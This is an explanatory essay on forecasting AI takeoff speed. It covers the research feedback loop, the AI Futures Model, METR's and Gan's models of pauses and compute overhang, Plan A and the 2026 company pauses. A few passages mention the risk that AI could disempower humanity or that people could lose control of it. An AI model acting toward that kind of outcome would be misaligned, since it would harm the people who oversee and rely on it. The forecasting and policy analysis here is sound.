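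Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They fitted two versions of a standard economic model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimates range from almost no replacement to easy replacement. According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the data suggest that software progress can't accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

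One reply to the objection is that developers already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones, and more research might improve those predictions. AI researchers could also favour ideas that need little computing power to test, and some improvements to algorithms need no experiments at all. Chan and colleagues present these as possibilities and ask for more data. The replies are strongest for work such as making existing code run faster, where a quick test shows whether a change helped. They are weaker for new model designs, because a design that does better in a small test may lose its advantage in a large one.

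Data could also be a bottleneck, because the supply of text from the internet may grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because success can be checked quickly, and the same is true of much of AI research. Tasks that AI can't do would also slow research, but Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that progress could still become explosive if automation of both software and hardware research advances quickly enough.

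### How strong the loop is in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that AI was speeding up the company's work but couldn't yet design and develop its own successor. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. To calculate this share, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each one. It used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check them.

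Davidson's formulas roughly imply that research should go 1.35 to 2.5 times faster if AI does 26% of the tasks. It should go at least five times faster if AI writes 80% of the code and research consists only of coding. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released in September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That fits the lower part of the range for 26%, and it suggests that writing code was only one of several things that took up researchers' time.

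The writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical, and in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. But flat results don't show that AI has left the pace of research unchanged, because a test on a fixed set of hard tasks can miss a speed-up from AI doing easier ones.

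Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct estimate of the loop's strength. They estimated how much the productivity of AI research rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Progress can accelerate without more chips or people only if each point adds at least 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they calculated that each point had added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

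At 9%, the loop has about three-fifths of the strength it needs to sustain itself. AI still speeds up research, but progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding chips and staff. As long as that is true, software improvements alone can't keep takeoff going, and its length depends heavily on how fast companies keep adding chips.

METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's co-authors, called the estimate's calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It relies on engineers' own reports, and companies publish no figures for how much computing power they use to run AI researchers. The 9% is also an average over a period when the effect was growing, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

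Crossing this threshold wouldn't guarantee a long acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its software that are easiest to test, and further gains then depend on progress on the rest. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them by a factor of 100 and can't improve the other, the total falls only by about half. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

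A spurt like this could shorten takeoff if it came just before the second milestone, but it could also end long before AI got there. METR's note lists several other reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and of chips for experiments. The note doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

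## The AI Futures Model and early or late arrival

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, follows a leading AI company from today's coding assistants to superintelligence. Its takeoff starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's whole coding staff. That is later than the start of Davidson's takeoff, and the model's takeoff continues past AGI, where Davidson's ends. The fastest takeoffs in the model are driven by AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments. Better choices can speed up research even if the company has only enough chips for a fixed number of experiments.

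The AI Futures Model takes the company's chips and staff in each future year as inputs and calculates how fast software improves. An earlier arrival in the model therefore usually means that software improved faster or that the Automated Coder needed less effective compute, not that the company bought more chips.

### Coding first, then research taste

The model's first stage ends when the Automated Coder arrives. The modellers estimate when this will happen using METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. They estimate how the horizon has grown with effective compute, then extend the trend to the horizon at which they think AI could replace human coders. The stage is short if the horizon doubles quickly, if each doubling is easier than the one before, or if a modest horizon is enough to replace human coders. It is longer if the growth of chips, investment or staff slows.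 The modellers expect doublings to get easier, because AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

Nobody knows what time horizon is enough. One participant in the online discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had seen required horizons of 3 years and 125 years, and thought AI would need a far shorter one before experiments and research taste became the main limits on progress.

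The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to AI whose research taste matches the best researcher's at the company, at which point the company no longer needs human researchers. The December model assumed that a researcher in the top 0.1% gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one.

How long this takes depends partly on how good AI's research taste is when it takes over coding, and on how quickly that taste improves with more effective compute. It also depends on how much research speeds up when coding is faster. The speedup may be small if the company is short of chips for experiments. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so the company's average taste rises slowly at first, then faster once AI has better taste than nearly everyone.

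### When better taste is enough

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help. In some simulations, it reaches superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence.

Better taste improves the software, and the improved AI has better taste again, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. The AI Futures Project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for a case in which gains in taste are enough to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, with no extra chips and no better coding. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and let β again measure how quickly ideas become harder to find. The ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is then:

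length of next doubling / length of last doubling = 2^(β/m − 1)

Doublings get shorter if m is greater than β. The median settings are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. In the earlier model the project built for its scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 45 months at the new ratio and 17 months at the old one.

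The new ratio is only a median. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shrink at least as quickly as in the earlier model. The project became less optimistic mainly because it estimated m from historical data on how quickly AI passed through the human range in other skills.

Takeoff can still be fairly quick without a taste-only singularity, because the company keeps adding chips. In the median simulation, superintelligence arrives five years after the Automated Coder, according to a summary of the model in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

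The weakest part of this stage is how it extrapolates from human taste to AI taste. If a researcher 3 standard deviations above the median has 3.7 times the median taste, the same curve gives an AI at 9 standard deviations about 50 times. The summary's writer had no idea whether that was right. One of the modellers replied with a survey of 12 people that roughly supported the curve, but only within the human range.

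### Takeoff forecasts and the 2026 updates

With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than one year after the Automated Coder, and a 43% chance that it would arrive less than three years after. Lifland's own overall estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%.

He raised the three-year figure more because the model leaves out AI's work on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. This work takes longer to have an effect than AI's work on software, but he thought a year might be enough for it to matter. He also expected companies with plenty of AI labour to choose research that needs fewer experiments. With their adjustments, Lifland's median was about two years and Kokotajlo's about one and a half, according to the summary, compared with five years in the median simulation. Much of the case for a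 short takeoff therefore comes from the forecasters' judgement about things outside the model.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New measurements had persuaded them that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought necessary for the Automated Coder from three years to one.

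Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about 1.5 years earlier. The expected time between the two milestones therefore changed little, although Kokotajlo adjusted his settings to make takeoff slightly faster. Most of the new evidence was about coding, and such evidence is more useful for predicting when takeoff starts than how long it lasts.

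In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on the leading company's revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up its software engineers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made engineers twice as fast and that the Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. He expected the gain, meaning the speedup minus one, to double every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put its arrival in spring 2028.

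Both new methods gave dates close to the one from the time horizon. This is mildly reassuring, though the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

Some changes in the August update slowed the modelled takeoff, and others sped it up. The model now includes what Ord calls the generation time, which is the time needed to train a new AI before the company can benefit from better algorithms. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland also raised his estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves and how valuable good taste is, which made takeoff faster. He did so after seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests research taste.

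Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, adjusted the simulated takeoffs directly. He thought automating hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he capped three-quarters of the simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years. He also gave a quarter of them a minimum of six months, in case real research has delays that the model lacks. All three forecasters now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates and takeoff lengths do not account for government limits or voluntary pauses.

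### Takeoff length by arrival date

Early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff in the simulations. The AI Futures Project looked at the simulations in which a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, arrived in 2027. In 35% of these, doubling times shrank faster than in the earlier model's median case, compared with about half that share among all simulations.

The project gives two explanations. One is that some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after AI takes over coding. The other is that the modellers assumed that if coding ability improves quickly, research taste probably does too. This may be sensible, but the simulations can't confirm it, because it was one of their inputs. The 35% also measures only the acceleration that comes from taste, and takeoff length depends on chips as well.

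In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a participant compared takeoff length in a few test runs, changing the setting for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets. Takeoff lasted 2.7 years when each doubling was somewhat easier than the last (a setting of 0.90) and over four years when all doublings were equally hard (1.00). This was surprising, because the time horizon is only supposed to determine when the Automated Coder arrives.

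Another participant suspected that takeoff was longer simply because it began later, when the company's chips and staff were growing more slowly. To test this, the participant delayed the Automated Coder in several ways.

| What delays the Automated Coder | Automated Coder arrives | Superintelligence arrives | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon doublings hardly get easier (0.99) | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
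| The horizon now doubles only every 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| AI needs the longest horizon the model allows, and doublings get slightly easier (0.95) | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| As in the row above, and the horizon now doubles every 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

Takeoff lasted about as long whatever caused the delay. The participant later added that a late Automated Coder also changes how efficiently AI codes when takeoff begins, but guessed that the slower growth of chips mattered more.

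These runs are better evidence than the 35% figure of how speeding AI up affects takeoff, because they don't change the settings for research taste. When software progress makes the Automated Coder arrive sooner in these runs, takeoff is also shorter, because AI then improves itself while the supply of chips is still growing quickly. But there are only a handful of runs, and they depend on the modellers' forecast of chip growth. If developers reached the Automated Coder sooner by buying chips early, and chip growth then slowed, takeoff could be longer.

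### Late takeoffs and accumulated chips

Forethought also expects later takeoffs to be slower. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 world, takeoff is probably very rapid and driven mostly by software. Forethought expects takeoff to be slower in the 2035 world and slower still in the 2045 world, where there might be time to use a lot of human-level AI labour before superintelligence arrives.

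One of its two reasons is that if AI is hard to improve, progress would be slow both before and after that date. The other is that AI will probably automate software research before chipmaking, so a late takeoff is more likely to depend on chip production.

Both reasons treat a late date as evidence about the technology, so they don't imply that delaying AI would make its takeoff slower.

Kokotajlo doubts the correlation in his own model. Part of him thinks a late takeoff should be extremely fast because vast amounts of computing power will have built up by then, which is the overhang argument. He also expects the first methods that work to use this power inefficiently, which would leave AI with large software gains that are easy to find.

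In METR's forecast of chip growth, which approximates the one in the AI Futures Model after 2030, computing power doubles in 2030, and its growth rate then falls gradually to 25% a year in 2058. By 2040 a company would have about 500 times as much computing power as in 2030, but that computing power would be growing by 73% a year instead of 100%. The company's human staff, which doubles every year until 2029, would be growing by only 10% a year.

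In the AI Futures Model, a 500-fold larger stock of chips matters less relative to somewhat slower growth than its size suggests, because the company has been using those chips all along. It needs more experiments every year to keep software improving at the same pace, because ideas become harder to find. In the test runs, the Automated Coder arrives late because it requires more effective compute, and the company uses much of the extra computing power to reach it. When takeoff begins, the company has more chips than it would have had in 2030, but its next software improvement is also harder to make.

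Kokotajlo's scenario needs a different cause of delay, such as a missing idea as important as the transformer. The model can't easily represent such a breakthrough because AI's abilities in the model rise smoothly with effective compute. Forethought's prediction is therefore more convincing if AI keeps improving in small steps, and Kokotajlo's is more convincing if progress stalls until a breakthrough.

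### Thirty-three parameters or eight

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and its creators estimated only some of them from data. METR found that changing one parameter, which sets how much easier each horizon doubling gets, could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The test runs suggest that changing it would also affect the length of takeoff. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, and wrote in December that disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than the exact values of the inputs.

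New evidence hasn't reduced the forecasters' disagreement either. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were no closer than before, even though Kokotajlo's median for top-expert-dominating AI was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

METR's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon at all. Its equation for the pace of research is:

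research pace = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI does, and C is computing power. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) set how much research speeds up with more labour and more computing power, respectively. METR's assumptions put α between about 0.1 and 0.35. If AI does 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as many people, but research goes only 1.6 to 5 times faster with the same chips.

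METR made the deliberately cautious assumptions that AI never takes over every task and that the company can't make up for slow human work on one task by doing more of another. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in late 2032, and most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research by 2035. Growth in computing power contributes more to this than growth in labour.

The simpler model also gives a reason why an early takeoff might be slower. If AI automates research by around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less computing power than today, because the number of AI coders has grown faster than the supply of chips. If automation comes around 2035, each coder has about as much as today. An early takeoff could therefore begin with a worse shortage of chips for experiments. METR's model can't show how much this would lengthen takeoff, because it has no separate term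 for research taste.

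## Pausing while the supply of chips keeps growing

In METR's simpler model, each AI researcher has more computing power if takeoff comes later. A pause is the most direct way to delay takeoff. If AI companies stop developing stronger systems for a year while chip factories keep running, they will have far more computing power when they resume, and they may then make the remaining progress faster.

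How much faster can be worked out from a takeoff model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures takeoff from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, the AI Futures Project's milestones. Gan uses the model mainly to study the risk that people lose control of AI, but one equation is enough to find the length of takeoff:

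dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is AI's capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. K is the company's computing power, and x is the share of it used to make AI more capable. At full speed, x is half. ε (epsilon) sets how much research speeds up with more computing power. φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises with F because more capable AI is better at AI research.

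Gan sets ε to 1/2, which means research needs four times the computing power to go twice as fast. Computing power doubles every six months, so chips alone double the speed of research every year. The productivity term rises tenfold over the whole range. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months. AI takes about 15 months to get halfway and about 3 months to do the rest.

The 18-month figure is a judgement that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and the values of ε and φ are assumptions. The model is therefore better for comparing takeoffs than for predicting them.

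### Five changes to the same takeoff

Suppose developers pause for 12 months as soon as they have the Automated Coder, and chips keep doubling every six months. To find how long the rest of takeoff lasts, first divide both sides of the equation by φ(F):

dF / φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt

Adding up the left side from F = 0 to F = 1 gives the total research that takeoff requires. This total is the same whenever takeoff happens. The right side adds up research capacity over time. If capacity is 1 when the Automated Coder arrives, it is 2^(t/12) after t months, so a full-speed takeoff uses:

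(12 / ln 2) × (2^(18/12) − 1) = 17.3 × 1.83 = 31.7

In other words, takeoff requires as much research as the company could do in 31.7 months with the chips it has at the start. After the pause, research capacity begins at 2 instead of 1. If T is the number of months that development then takes:

2 × 17.3 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 31.7

2^(T/12) = 1.914

T = 12 × log₂(1.914) = 11.2 months

The pause therefore cuts the active part of takeoff from 18 months to 11.2 months. The productivity term φ(F) has dropped out, so this figure doesn't depend on how strongly AI speeds up its own development, as long as full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months.

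The table gives the same calculation for four other changes. The figures are calculated from Gan's settings, but Gan did not publish them as a comparison. Month 0 is when the Automated Coder arrives in the baseline, and the last column gives the peak speed of progress, reached just before takeoff ends.

| What changes | Active takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Active length | Maximum speed (baseline = 1) |
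|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 0 | Month 18 | 18 months | 1 |
| 12-month pause, chips keep growing | Month 12 | Month 23.2 | 11.2 months | 1.35 |
| Automated Coder arrives 12 months early, chips as before | Month −12 | Month 14.6 | 26.6 months | 0.82 |
| Twice the computing power throughout | Month 0 | Month 14.4 | 14.4 months | 1.15 |
| 12-month pause, chips frozen until it ends | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months | 1 |
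| No pause, chips frozen throughout | Month 0 | Month 31.7 | 31.7 months | 0.35 |

The third and fourth rows both show faster AI progress, and their takeoffs end within days of each other. But the early Automated Coder makes takeoff 8.6 months longer, because developers begin it with a quarter of the chips, while the extra computing power makes takeoff 3.6 months shorter.

The row with twice the computing power assumes that the extra chips don't make the Automated Coder arrive sooner. A company with twice the chips has as many as it would normally have six months later. If it also reached the Automated Coder six months sooner, it would begin takeoff with as many chips as in the baseline, and takeoff would again last 18 months.

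In this model, a pause speeds up the development that follows, but never enough to make up the lost time. The 12-month pause shortens the remaining work by 6.8 months, so takeoff ends 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause. The time saved depends on how quickly the supply of chips grows. If the supply doubled once a year instead of twice, and takeoff without a pause still lasted 18 months, the same pause would save only 4.4 months, cutting active development to 13.6 months.

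In the test runs of the AI Futures Model, by contrast, a late Automated Coder led to a longer takeoff, because the Automated Coder needed more effective compute and chip growth had slowed by then. In Gan's model, the company already has the Automated Coder and waits, and the chip supply keeps doubling at the same rate however long it waits.

### Where the pause falls

Whether the 12-month pause shortens takeoff depends on whether the pause itself counts as part of takeoff. If the Automated Coder arrives the day before the pause, the calendar time between the two milestones is 23.2 months, five months longer than without a pause. If it arrives the day after the pause ends, takeoff lasts 11.2 months, even though the two cases are otherwise almost the same.

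A pause in the middle of takeoff delays the end much more than an early one. Suppose developers stop for a year at about month 15, when AI is halfway through the range. Research capacity doubles during the pause, so they cover the second half in about 1.5 months instead of 2.9. Takeoff still ends about 10.6 months late, because there was little work left for the additional chips to speed up. Developers also go through the steepest part of takeoff faster, with a maximum speed 1.84 times the baseline.

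A growing supply of chips need not speed up AI development, because companies could keep most of the chips out of capability research. Gan shows that a company starting a year late can repeat the full-speed takeoff exactly by using one eighth of its computing power for this research, instead of the usual half. The company can use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Takeoff then lasts 18 months and ends at month 30, just as it would if chip factories had stopped for the year. But the company could speed up at any moment by moving the other chips to capability research, so somebody has to enforce the limit.

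Limits on the share of computing power used for research also have to be severe to lengthen takeoff much, because chip growth keeps offsetting them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), halving that share from 50% to 25% lengthens takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months. Gan estimates that a rule binding three competing companies, chosen to serve their joint interests, would lengthen takeoff to 69 months. By the same formula, this requires cutting the research share to about 0.06%, roughly one eight-hundredth of its usual level. Even that cut makes takeoff less than four times as long, because computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime.

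### A rival that advances in secret

More chips also give countries less warning if one of them breaks an agreement to pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines two countries that stop improving AI while one is six months behind the other. Gan asks how long the country behind would need to reach the level where the leader stopped if it secretly resumed.

At the start of the pause, the trailing country is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from copying the leader. In Gan's calibration, copying closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. The country then has to rely on its own research, which is much slower than the leader's.

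A country's research speeds up as its computing power grows, even while both countries keep to the agreement. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.74 months after two, although neither country's AI has improved. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would be in time at the beginning of the pause but too late after a year.

A more equal rival would catch up sooner. If the country behind had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start and 1.2 months after two years.

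Gan then estimates how long such an agreement could last. Shorter warning requires more inspection, and at some point the burden of inspection outweighs what a country gains from the pause. That happens after 18.9 months in the main example, where chips double every six months, and would happen after 10.9 months if they doubled every three. These dates, unlike the shrinking catch-up time, depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, including the value each country places on survival and on control of AI, for which there is no evidence.

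Catching up during a pause also doesn't guarantee reaching top-expert-dominating AI first. In one of Gan's simulations, the country behind breaks the agreement immediately while the leader pauses for the full 36 months. The leader loses its lead but still gets there first after it restarts, because it makes much better progress with its own research. A secret advance is decisive only if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm.

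The model takes chip growth as given, and Gan acknowledges that a slowdown could change how much companies invest. If the agreement also stopped computing power from growing, a country that broke it in the second year would begin with no more chips than it had on the first day, so the catch-up time would stay the same.

### The 2023 argument about overhang

The objection that a pause might make later progress faster became common in 2023, after an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hadshar and Lintz's example of a ban on large training runs and Riché's warning that a pause could backfire are both part of this debate.

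One reply was that a pause would still cause some delay. A rough estimate assumed that better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better chips, so a six-month pause in work on algorithms but not chips would leave a net delay of three months. Similarly, with Gan's settings, a six-month pause at the Automated Coder shortens the active part of takeoff by 3.6 months, so takeoff ends 2.4 months later than it would without the pause.

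But the open letter asked for a pause years before AI could do that kind of work. If the Automated Coder is five years away and Gan's equation holds until then, a six-month pause today would delay the Automated Coder by about a week and shorten takeoff by about four days. Takeoff shortens so little because developers would have used nearly all the additional chips by the time it begins. On this calculation, an early pause does little harm through overhang, but it also gains almost no time.

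That result is probably too extreme, because it depends on computing power being a full substitute for time. Some research has to happen in sequence, as Sandberg argued, and people can't make up six missed months of it just by using larger computers afterwards. The more such work there is, the more a pause delays AI and the less the accumulated chips speed it up afterwards.

The supply of chips may also grow more slowly than the objection assumes, because investors might spend less on them if nobody could train a better model. If computing power doubled once during a 12-month pause instead of twice, the active part of takeoff would last 14.4 months instead of 11.2. A short pause with a known end might not reduce this spending, since investors would expect to need the chips soon. Companies could also keep buying chips to serve customers with existing models.

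### Limiting chips and limiting algorithms

Another reply to the overhang objection is to restrict chips along with training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, and track AI chips to verify that nobody exceeds the limit. The agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence, but people could keep using current AI.

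An agreement to track where chips are wouldn't stop their number from rising. If factories kept supplying chips for permitted uses, the end of the agreement could still release a large overhang of computing power. In Gan's model, takeoff stays at 18 months only if computing power itself stops growing during the pause.

Even under a complete freeze on chips, algorithms could keep improving unless the agreement also restricted research. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant argued that researchers who could still communicate freely would probably find a learning algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres of little use. The participant wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research, much as the United States has restricted publication on some military uses of radar.

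Another participant in that discussion preferred heavy restrictions on the supply of chips and thought these might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if work on algorithms continued. The length of the delay depends on how much researchers can discover without bigger computers. A third participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

The transformer is the best-known example of such dependence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports an estimate that switching to it from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, was equivalent to having 6 times as much computing power at about 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as much at about 10^17 FLOP. A researcher limited to small experiments would have seen much less reason to switch.

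Scale dependence makes a chip limit more effective while it lasts, because researchers miss ideas that help only in large training runs. But it may also make progress more abrupt when the limit ends. If developers already know a design like the transformer, making training runs 100 times larger brings its own benefit and also makes the design nearly five times as valuable.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) go further in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and link all progress to chips. In their model, investment in computing power also drives improvements in algorithms, so the growth rate of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power would then double the time the horizon takes to double. They describe their experimental evidence for this as limited. The model also assumes that software could not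 keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, but a chip limit would have to prevent that acceleration if the feedback loop became strong enough.

### Plan A

The most detailed plan for slowing AI down, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, lets computing power grow. In July 2026, the group called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the plan's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action. The group recommends this course but doesn't predict that it will happen.

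According to Gan, the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029 under the plan, pause when AI matches top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds an earlier stop, in which countries declare their computing power and halt all new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes under rules that require leading companies to publish their algorithms.

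The two governments would control the supply of new chips and send them only to data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In the early 2030s, the governments would then advance AI by raising a shared limit on capability at the same rate in both countries. Chip production would rise so much in the scenario that a public dividend tied to computing power would grow from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

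The plan instead aims to slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. It relies on openness to weaken the incentive to race for secret methods. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* pointed out that with so many chips installed, an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough would have a much larger effect than in a world that had restricted chips and let algorithms advance.

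The overhang could be very large by 2040. If computing power doubled every six months through the five-year pause, it would grow about 1,000-fold. Gan's equation implies that research that would have taken 18 months in 2035 would take one month in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo describes a cap-and-trade system for computing power that would hold growth to one doubling a year. If computing power itself grew at that rate, the same research would take about five months. Both estimates extrapolate the equation beyond top-expert-dominating AI, where Gan's model stops.

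Plan A's takeoff would therefore be very long, if takeoff is defined as ending with superintelligence, but its final stage could be very fast. Its supporters would accept this because they expect humans and trustworthy AI to control the restart. Astral Codex Ten says that superintelligence arrives soon after 2040 in the scenario mainly for the sake of the story, and that AI systems could wait until 2100 if they needed to.

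It would be more worrying if the agreement broke down before then, because every country would have far more chips than in 2029 and good reason to use them immediately. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan to destroy the computing power that countries built after the agreement. Each country could hold switches that disable the other's chips, or they could put new data centres in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. If this worked, a collapse would leave both sides with roughly the chips they had when the agreement began. But the plan requires governments to destroy some of their most valuable equipment just when they have stopped trusting each other.

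The pause also can't last indefinitely. A secret project might eventually make dangerous progress with hidden chips, though the AI Futures Project expects this to take more than a decade. Ordinary improvements in chips and algorithms could also make dangerous training runs possible for a university laboratory. Gan's catch-up times suggest that growth in computing power could strain the agreement sooner, unless inspectors get faster during the pause.

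### Company limits and pauses in 2026

Other proposals would slow individual companies without an agreement between countries. Gan lists four from the AI Futures Project. The simplest is for a company to temporarily stop capability research and use all its computing power to serve customers. The supply of chips would keep growing, and revenue from customers would help pay for it, so this resembles the 12-month pause that shortens the active part of takeoff to 11.2 months.

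The second rule would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable, a tenth of the usual share. Gan's equation then gives a takeoff of about 33 months. Computing power still grows about 46-fold over that time, but the company can't suddenly apply it all to research while the rule is in force.

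One of the remaining options would make companies do their research with AI that is nine months old, which would weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research. The other would limit the risk of catastrophe companies may create each month, which would make them slow down as their systems become more dangerous. Neither option acts on chips directly.

According to Gan's summary, Amodei argued in 2026 that slowing capability gains could give safety work another year or two. If companies slowed down by doing less research but kept buying chips, they would have to keep limiting research after that time or face the same overhang as after a pause. Amodei announced a much shorter delay, postponing Anthropic's next large training run by six weeks. Gan's equation implies that if Anthropic had stopped all capability research for six weeks at the Automated Coder milestone, it would have delayed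 the end of takeoff by only a little over two weeks.

OpenAI paused training in response to safety failures, not to change the pace of takeoff. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks in August and had held its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. In late September, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), it stopped training its newest models until it was confident it had better safeguards. Stopping a training run doesn't cancel orders for chips. In Gan's model, a complete two-week halt at the Automated Coder would delay the end of takeoff by about five days, and OpenAI's two-week pause covered only part of its research.

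Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan doesn't expect it to slow them down, because each company still gains as much from putting more of its chips into research.

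## From AI capability to economic growth

Pauses and chip limits affect how quickly AI becomes more capable. The economy speeds up only when people put AI to work, which may take much longer. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI would take about 3 years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He thought organizations would take about 10 years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, assuming the AI does what people want.

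He had several reasons for expecting this lag. Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect economic growth. Workers and companies that AI is about to replace will try to keep it out. People will probably hesitate to let AI make important decisions, even with strong evidence that it is safe, so AI's work will often have to wait for a person to decide.

If deployment is the slower process, faster capability progress hardly shortens economic takeoff. Suppose organizations can hand over at most 7.5% of all tasks to AI each year. Going from 20% to 95% of tasks then takes 10 years, whether AI takes 3 years or 1 to master them. Even if the last stage of the rollout couldn't begin until AI could do everything, cutting capability takeoff from 3 years to 1 would save at most 2 of the 10 years.

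Davidson expects much less delay inside AI companies, so AI's abilities could get far ahead of its effect on the wider economy. He gave a 15% chance that, by the time AI could disempower humanity, it would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to world output, the value of about 6% of cognitive tasks.

But he wasn't confident that growth would lag. A leading company might keep its best AI for research, then sell it widely once further research brought smaller gains. By then the AI could be superhuman, and it might persuade regulators, by honest argument, to lift rules that had held back earlier systems. Growth delayed for years could then come very suddenly.

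### Firms that wait for better AI

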